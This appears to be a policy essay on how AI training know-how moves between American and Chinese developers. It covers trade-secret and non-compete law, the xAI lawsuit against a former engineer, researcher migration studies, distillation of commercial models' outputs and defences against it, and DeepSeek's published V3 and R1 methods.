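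Many American states give employers two further tools. One is the non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. The other is the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a court act against someone whose new job is so similar to the old one that they could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, rejects both. Its courts turned down inevitable disclosure because it would have the same effect as a non-compete. To prove misappropriation there, the old employer has to show that somebody improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not merely that they possess it.

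California generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday. There is decent evidence that non-compete rules affect how often people move. Michigan began to enforce the agreements in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an old statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with those in other states and found that the Michigan inventors changed employers less often after the repeal. The drop was sharper for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

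Britain gives employers more time. A company there can put departing staff on "garden leave", during which they do no work but are still paid and bound by their duties as employees. Courts will also enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was keeping some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, with pay. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate that RAND's researchers cited, it would fall by nearly two thirds over that year, and much of a departing researcher's specific knowledge would be out of date by the end.

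These rules mostly affect people who move between companies under the same courts. A British judge can stop an engineer from starting at a rival in London, but has much less power over one who has moved to Beijing. Breaking enforced leave still costs such a person money and risks a lawsuit, so the rules may deter some people.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

The best-known recent dispute over a departing AI researcher involves a move between two American companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data, and fraud. The company alleges he uploaded its entire code base to a personal account. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take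 To OpenAI, Suit Says*, it also alleges he changed the password on an account that held the files, then confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note. Li denies wrongdoing.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), issued five days after xAI filed suit, required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. Until xAI confirmed that its confidential information in his possession was gone, he could not take any generative AI role at a competitor or discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to him.

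For a few weeks, Li was under something close to a non-compete, in a state that does not enforce them. But the restriction depended on the files. If he had taken only what he remembered, there would have been nothing to delete, and xAI would have struggled to get the order.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed an amended version of this suit in February because it pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI. The next version, which xAI filed in March, concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and in the training that follows a model's main run, and wanted what Li knew about both. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses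 Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Lin dismissed this version too, in June, without leave to try again. She held that asking candidates about past work is routine, and that one could not infer from it that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.

The separate suit against Li was still open then. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that a criminal investigation had also begun by September 2025. The allegation that Li took files remains unproven, and the claim that OpenAI induced him to do so has failed. The case is more useful for showing that courts and prosecutors respond strongly to an uploaded code base and hardly at all to a job interview, although a well-prepared interviewer might learn more in an hour than anyone could from a week with the code.

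### How many people move to China

When eight people go from xAI to OpenAI, American companies learn about one another, but China learns nothing directly. Such moves still matter indirectly because they increase the number of people who know a method and could later take it abroad.

The most direct evidence on movement to China comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its sample was 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

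Ten departures in about six years is under two percent a year. With a sample this small, the true six-year share could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent. The people who left were unusually prominent. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

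A study of DeepSeek's staff seems at first to contradict this. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2025), examines where the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers had worked. Only 24 percent had any American ties, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States. Johnston and Zegart's 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 researchers named on seven papers. Of the 271 with traceable affiliations, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The update concludes that America has a retention problem, because it trains researchers who then leave.

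The data can't support that conclusion because the sample included only people who had written a paper for a Chinese company. A Chinese researcher who went to Stanford and then spent ten years at Google would normally not appear in it, so a high share of returners is close to guaranteed. A study of how many people leave America has to start with people in America, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

More than half of the traceable authors behind one of China's best-known AI companies apparently never held a post abroad, and the study is much better evidence of this than of leakage. Those authors did not learn what they know about training models as employees of an American laboratory. Even the 80 authors with some American affiliation are weak evidence of leakage, since a year at a university does not give anyone access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's unpublished methods.

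Some senior people have left American laboratories for Chinese companies, and these are the moves that bear most directly on secrecy. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind who had spent about seventeen years at Google, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI division. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, went to Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both moves were public and, as far as anyone has shown, lawful. Nobody has measured how much either helped the new employer. But someone in Wu's position would know a great deal about which of Google's research approaches had worked and, unlike Ding's tiny start-up, ByteDance has the chips and engineers to act on that knowledge.

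China has meanwhile tried to limit movement in the other direction. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. These are press accounts of informal instructions, so it is uncertain how widely the restrictions apply. If the accounts are accurate, Chinese officials also believe that researchers take valuable knowledge with them when they travel. The limits may hurt China too, since researchers who stay at home miss conversations at foreign conferences where they might learn of other people's unpublished results.

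### Does secrecy keep tacit knowledge in?

Critics of training secrecy can argue that a developer gains little by leaving methods out of its papers when the people who know them can take jobs elsewhere. Defenders can reply that if tacit knowledge moves only with people, and few people move to China, then it is the part of a laboratory's knowledge that a rival state will find hardest to get.

Defenders of secrecy are right that tacit knowledge is hard to get, but this supports their case less than it seems to. If documents cannot convey tacit knowledge, withholding them does not protect it. It is protected because most of the people who have it stay where they are. The best reply is that documents and experience are worth more together. A detailed paper may be of little use to a beginner but show an experienced team in Hangzhou exactly what to try next. This seems right to me, but it is an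 argument about the part of the knowledge that can be written down.

A low rate of departure also gives a method only limited protection, because a rival state needs just one person who knows it. Suppose fifty researchers know a method and each has the same chance of moving to China as the people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about 1.7 percent a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one moves within a year is 1 − 0.983^50, or about 58 percent. If only five people know the method, it is about 8 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because the sample consisted of researchers who had studied in China, and the rate for a laboratory's whole staff is presumably lower. They suggest that the number of people who know a method matters at least as much as how loyal or settled those people are.

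Not every researcher who moves would be useful. One person may know how to clean data but nothing about reinforcement learning, and a skill that depends on a team may not transfer when one member leaves. Hiring one good researcher is often enough to gain a short insight, but probably not the ability to run an entire frontier project.

### The cost of keeping foreign researchers out

If knowledge reaches a rival country through people who move there, a government could try to prevent this by excluding researchers from that country. The same Carnegie sample gives a rough idea of the effect. If the United States had turned away all 100 researchers, it would have prevented ten moves to China but lost the 87 people who stayed. Many of those 87 would presumably have worked in China instead, so the policy would have given China far more researchers than it kept away.

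The Paulson Institute, a think tank, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. No plausible training programme could replace them quickly. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) sees limited evidence of new investment on the necessary scale and warns of "capacity erosion rather than strategic gain".

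Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist sympathies. The American government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The delay may well have dated his knowledge of particular American projects, but he kept the ability to build and run a rocket programme, which China lacked.

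A government can also drive people away without banning anyone. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025) reports that many Chinese researchers have trouble getting visas and avoid leaving the United States for fear of being refused re-entry. Companies can have the same effect. A second researcher named Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's public description of China as an adversarial nation. He stayed in the American industry, but others in his position might leave it.

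Fewer talented researchers now come to the United States. The American share of the sampled NeurIPS researchers fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. As a result, fewer people could carry American methods home, but more of the world's best researchers are in China, looking for the same methods.

The case for excluding researchers is stronger when the exclusion is narrow. A laboratory could restrict a few especially sensitive projects to a small, vetted group and leave the rest of its hiring unchanged. It would lose much less talent that way, and it would not have to rely on nationality, which is a crude guide to who will leave. Of the 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample, 87 did not leave.

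## Learning from a model's answers: distillation

A rival that can put questions to a company's model can train its own model on the answers, without a spy or a recruit. This is called distillation, and it now dominates American complaints about how Chinese companies build their models. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that the technique itself is ordinary (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The big American companies distil their own largest models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and academics distil commercial models in their research with little objection. The companies object when someone uses their outputs to train a competing model, which their terms of service forbid.

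### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The student is already a capable language model.

The student's developer first chooses tasks, say a hundred thousand programming problems of a kind that the student handles badly. It sends them to the teacher, saves the replies, and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code and dropping whatever fails its tests. In supervised fine-tuning, the student then learns to predict the remaining replies, much as it once learned to predict web pages. Next, in reinforcement learning, the student tries each task many times by itself, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that data sets for the fine-tuning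 stage have held around a million prompts, and finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

Distillation used to mean something more exact. In the version that Google researchers described in 2015, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that, partway through a proof, the teacher gives a probability of 70% to "therefore" as the next word, 20% to "so" and 10% to "hence". If p is the teacher's distribution over possible next tokens w and q is the student's, training reduces the divergence between them:

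KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

This is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The student learns from one position in one proof that all three words would work, and how good each is.

Customers of a commercial model usually have to train on its text alone because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, most frontier models do not expose their probabilities. If the teacher wrote "therefore", the student's loss at that position is −log q("therefore"), where q is the student's distribution, and the text doesn't show how likely the teacher was to write "so" or "hence" instead. Averaged over many replies, though, this loss equals KL(p‖q), where p is the teacher's distribution, plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. Text is therefore a noisy sample of the same information, and an outsider can partly make up for the missing probabilities by collecting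 a lot more of it.

The developer can also have the teacher score the student's own attempts and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Some news coverage treats this as if it were all that distillation involves. The News, for example, described the technique as having an older, more powerful model evaluate a newer one's answers.

A student model can learn more from having its own attempts graded by a stronger model than from imitating that model's answers. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment in which small students consulted a closed model during long tasks. The student reached 59.8 points when training used the closed model's advice to score the student's own attempts, 55.4 when it imitated the replies, and 47.5 with consultation but no distillation. Lambert nonetheless doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as graders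 at scale, because the scores are messy and reinforcement learning needs so many of them that it would cost too much.

### Capability without the recipe

A distiller learns from a teacher's answers, which show what the teacher can do. It does not need to know the teacher's architecture, the proportions of its training data, how much compute it used or which experiments failed. Withholding these details therefore gives a developer no protection against distillation. OpenAI's secrecy about how it made GPT-4, for example, did not make GPT-4's answers any less useful to a distiller.

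There is some overlap in the case of data. Companies spend heavily on examples of good work, and a distiller can get similar examples without paying for them. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. But the distiller gets new, similar examples and learns little about which sources the competitor used or how it mixed them.

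Restricting a model's outputs, and above all hiding its reasoning traces, does slow rivals. A trace shows the student model how to reach an answer, and the student can apply that method to other problems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide their models' full traces or replace them with summaries, at least in part. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert guesses that Google stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation. Outside researchers had been building on those traces, so hiding traces also takes something from the public.

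In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested how much hiding helps by having a teacher with 14 billion parameters (weights) answer 10,000 prompts, altering the answers in nine ways, and training a student with 7 billion parameters on each version. Removing the reasoning cut the student's score on competition mathematics problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. It didn't affect the student's programming, presumably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. The other defences barely worked. Thorough paraphrasing left the student slightly better at mathematics, and replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones mostly made it worse at conversation.

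The gap was even larger in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). Three small student models scored between 30% and 75% on school-level word problems after training on full traces, but between 4% and 6% after training on final answers.

Both experiments probably overstate the protection. A student trained only on final answers learns to answer without reasoning first, so part of the fall in its performance is damage that a competent distiller would avoid. Such a distiller could have the student write its own reasoning and keep only the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that students trained on the reasoning summaries of commercial frontier models still gained a meaningful amount of ability.

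Allouah and colleagues also tested defences that subtly change how a teacher writes to make its traces less useful for training. The best existing defence seemed to cut a student's score on word problems from 57% to 34%, but training that gave more weight to the most instructive traces brought the score back up to 52%. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy by five points and almost tripled the time it took to write each answer.

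Keeping a model in-house prevents distillation only until its release, and rivals may then move quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during one Chinese company's distillation campaign, that company moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that uses a model internally for six months before selling it is protected from distillation for that time, regardless of how much it publishes about its methods. Few companies want to wait that long, and Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will stop selling API access to its models.

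### The accusations

DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to face the charge in public. When it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, unnamed sources alleged that it had distilled OpenAI's o1 without permission, according to Quanta Magazine. In a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Defense One (2026) quotes more careful wording from OpenAI, which describes evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" and leaves open whether those attempts produced a better model.

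Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave a more detailed account eleven days later. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for over 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude partly as a grader, and that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. It attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records that outsiders cannot check.

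In June Anthropic accused a much larger company, Alibaba, of distilling Claude. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If the exchange count is right, Alibaba had more exchanges with Claude in six weeks than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies together.

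On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities, which he described as based mainly in China. He named no companies, and he conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

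The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further on 8 September. Their joint advisory alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered no direct evidence of state direction, which would be a much stronger claim than awareness.

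Some of the advisory's allegations are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3, its general-purpose model. Several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out months after the original R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and by late July Moonshot was denying that it had built K3 by distillation. Moonshot would therefore have had a few weeks at most to use Fable 5's answers in training K3, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model. Moonshot may still have queried Fable 5 heavily and used the answers for something else.

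The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They did not estimate that cost.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

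Chinese researchers' descriptions of their own use of American models are better evidence than this accusation and denial. For the same story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model. OpenAI had first released a version of o1 only that September. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

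These documents show that Chinese researchers train on the outputs of American models, and that they could start within about two months of a new model's release. They don't show how much this helped China's best models, because fine-tuning a model on 10,750 examples at a university is a much smaller task than building one. The government documents in the review encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

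### Use by the Chinese military

Chinese military institutions also use distillation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could handle sensitive military source code. Because they could not use a foreign model on classified material, they had GPT-3.5 summarise code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a system that monitors social media.

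Distillation suits an army because it produces a small model that the army controls. But GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were never the best models in their makers' later ranges, and a good open-weight model could probably have written the same summaries. Some of the other papers, such as one on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, describe distillation with no apparent American teacher model. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the most valuable thing to copy is step-by-step reasoning, where American laboratories lead most clearly. If so, the papers that matter are those that report success in copying the reasoning of a current frontier model. The papers on Unit 96941's project and the social media monitor don't report this.

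### What a student gains, and where it falls short

Experiments from 2026 show that distillation usually improves the student model, but that the student usually stays well below its teacher on hard or unfamiliar problems. In the study by Allouah and colleagues, the undefended teacher solved 87% of school-level word problems and a student less than half its size solved 57%, about two thirds of the teacher's score. On competition mathematics, the teacher scored 62% and the student 15%, about a quarter of the teacher's score.

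Distilled students also struggle with new kinds of task. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested one on a selected set of 44 tasks unlike those it had trained on. The teacher succeeded 20 times, while the student succeeded 9 times in one run and 11 in another, about half as often. A separate comparison on 18 hard tasks varied how much of the teacher's reasoning the student saw. Students scored highest, at 44%, when the reasoning was capped at 1,500 characters. The score fell to 17% with a 3,000-character cap and to 6% with no reasoning at all. Seeing more of the teacher's reasoning apparently doesn't always help, if the student can't follow it that far.

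One explanation for these limits is that distillation mostly makes a student more reliable at what it can already sometimes do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this with small students that train on their own attempts, using the teacher's probabilities as corrections. In all 27 comparisons, a student's accuracy on a single try after distillation was lower than the share of problems the original student could solve at least once in many tries. Distillation barely changed which problems a student could solve at all, and two of the students lost more solvable problems than they gained. Students with fewer parameters also ended up farther below the teacher.

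Distillation even made some students worse at certain tasks in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026). *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student that matches its teacher on one benchmark may have lost something the benchmark doesn't measure. This would fit Kratsios's claim that distilled models merely appear to match the originals on selected tests.

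Chinese companies may still be able to surpass their teacher models this way. The student models in most of these experiments are tiny, with between half a billion and nine billion parameters. Most of the experiments also stop after distillation, whereas a serious developer continues training for months. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of its larger Claude Opus, which he attributes partly to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Lebovic argues that the claim in the White House memo was true until recently but no longer always holds, and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

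### How much of China's progress came from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, and neither offered a measurement. Anthropic is closer to Washington's view, saying that Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It knows more than most about the traffic on its own service, but it also competes with these companies and campaigns for controls on chip sales to China.

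Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, enough for a small experiment by a team that most of the company may not have known about. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts their combined 16.4 million exchanges at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 was about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies may have collected around eight to twenty times as much. He thinks that could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he would not call distillation a crucial factor, and he does not expect anyone to be able to express its effect as a number of months.

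The count covers only what Anthropic noticed on its own service up to February. The Alibaba campaign would add a lot to it. Tokens are also a crude measure, since a company may throw most of them away or use the teacher model for routine work such as cleaning data it already has.

The better argument for a modest effect is that much of the improvement in today's models comes from reinforcement learning, which follows fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. At this later stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, not from another model's text, and generating those attempts takes a lot of compute. The developer also needs varied tasks and reliable ways to check the results, which it has to build or buy. Lambert argues that the share of final performance that distillation can explain has shrunk as reinforcement learning has grown.

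But reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a teacher can make them much more likely. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries and gets 16 tries at each problem. The chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. If imitating a teacher raises its success rate to one in twenty, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. A student that already succeeds one time in ten has an 82% chance without any help, and doubling its success rate only raises that to 97%. These numbers are made up, but they show why distillation might matter a great deal when a company enters a new field and very little once it is established there. Lambert gives research-level physics, in which American laboratories are far ahead, as an example of a field where distillation would help.

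Distillation can probably also be replaced, at a price. American laboratories buy examples of expert work from specialised suppliers, who pay scientists, programmers and doctors to write out their reasoning. China has no comparable industry, according to an essay by Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026. The essay describes distillation as a shortcut for independent companies with too little good data, and predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback. It also argues that laboratories inside large technology companies need distillation much less, and notes that Anthropic had not accused any of them of distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, which weakens that part of the argument, as a large company may distil simply because it is cheap.

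Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers some benefit, that public information does not show how much, and that it is unlikely to be the primary reason they keep up. Her judgement seems about right. Measuring the benefit properly would require training the same large model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without. Moonshot or Alibaba could do this, but neither has much reason to publish the result.

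Neither view does much to support withholding training details. If Washington is right, Chinese companies caught up mainly by training on American models' answers, which withholding those details does not prevent. If the people close to the developers are right, the companies caught up mostly through their own work. A defender of secrecy could reply that rivals copy answers because they lack the training details, and would be further along if they had both. That could be true, and heavy distillation is consistent with it. But even a company with all the details would still need millions of worked examples, and it would have a strong reason to keep getting them from an American model as long as they cost only a few cents each.

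## Reaching the same methods independently: DeepSeek and reasoning models

Even if a developer guarded its files, kept all its staff and sold no outputs, a rival might still arrive at the same methods through its own research. The best-documented examples come from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. In December 2024 it released V3, which scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It published unusually detailed accounts of both, so outsiders can check which methods it took from public papers and which it worked out itself.

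### How V3 saves compute

V3 is a transformer modified to be cheaper to train and run. The largest saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary transformer uses every parameter to process every token. V3 divides most of its parameters into small blocks called experts, and in each layer a component called the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about one in eighteen, on any one token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

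Google researchers had described versions of this design in 2017 and 2021, and the French company Mistral released the weights of one, Mixtral, in late 2023. DeepSeek used smaller and more numerous experts, which it had described in early 2024, and added a new way to spread tokens among them. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software lowers the number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

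V3 also saves memory. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and in a long conversation this record fills much of the chip's memory. V3 compresses this record. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, V3 stores roughly c = Wh, where W is a learned matrix that turns a long list into a short one, and expands c when needed. Each layer stores 576 numbers per token, where standard attention of the same size would store 32,768. DeepSeek invented this technique and published it with its V2 model in May 2024. The problem was well known, and Google researchers had already published simpler ways of shrinking the record.

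V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were usual. This doubles the theoretical speed, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can ruin the accuracy of every number scaled with it. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They also noticed that their chips, Nvidia's H800s, kept only about 14 bits of precision in long sums, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2%, so they moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms.

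The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents this as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model, but it was the first only among methods explained in public. The American company Inflection had announced in November 2023 that it trained its Inflection-2 model with 8-bit arithmetic, using about 10^25 FLOP, but it did not publish how. About a year later, DeepSeek apparently worked out how to do this for itself, with help from public research on smaller models. Anyone who had read Inflection's announcement also knew that training a model of that size with 8-bit arithmetic was possible.

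DeepSeek's engineers also wrote software that lets chips calculate while they exchange data. Without it, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. The files that Linwei Ding took from Google dealt with the same general problem, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek needed anyone else's files to solve its version.

### What V3 cost

Because DeepSeek published V3's size and the amount of data it used, anyone can estimate the training compute. For each token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives:

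6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million hours of chip time, including 2.664 million for the main training run. Together, these figures imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second, a little over a third of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is believable, so the two disclosures are consistent. To understate the compute for this run, DeepSeek would have had to lie about the amount of data as well. It could not easily have lied about the model's size, since the weights are public.

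At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 2.788 million hours cost $5.576 million, the figure that American security agencies later called misleading. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself says that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out wages, any failed runs during that research, and the price of the cluster's 2,048 chips. If each chip cost $30,000, the chips would cost about $61 million in total.

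So the final run would cost $5.576 million for someone who already had the hardware and knew exactly what to do. That figure leaves out the research, and a published recipe is valuable to a rival because it lets them skip much of that work.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the excitement about V3 by arguing that the model was roughly where existing trends would have put it. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he estimated that costs had historically fallen about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models by about a factor of two on the same scale. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost for V3 about eight times lower than that of American models developed a year earlier.

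Amodei's numbers are at least consistent with each other. He said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, as quoted in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and eight times V3's figure is about $45 million. As a competitor, he had reasons to play V3 down, but the slower trend RAND's researchers cite, about 2.8-fold a year, would put the equivalent American model at a similar cost, about $32 million.

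If Amodei is right, American companies had found savings of about the same size at around the same time but had mostly not published them. Keeping them private did not stop DeepSeek from finding its own. Nobody outside those companies can tell whether DeepSeek found the same techniques or different ones that save as much.

### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models offer a better test because the dates are clear. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long series of reasoning steps before it answers. It was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the full reasoning traces from users.

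DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November, and Alibaba followed about a week later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1 first appeared, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and an account of its training. Moonshot AI announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same day. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

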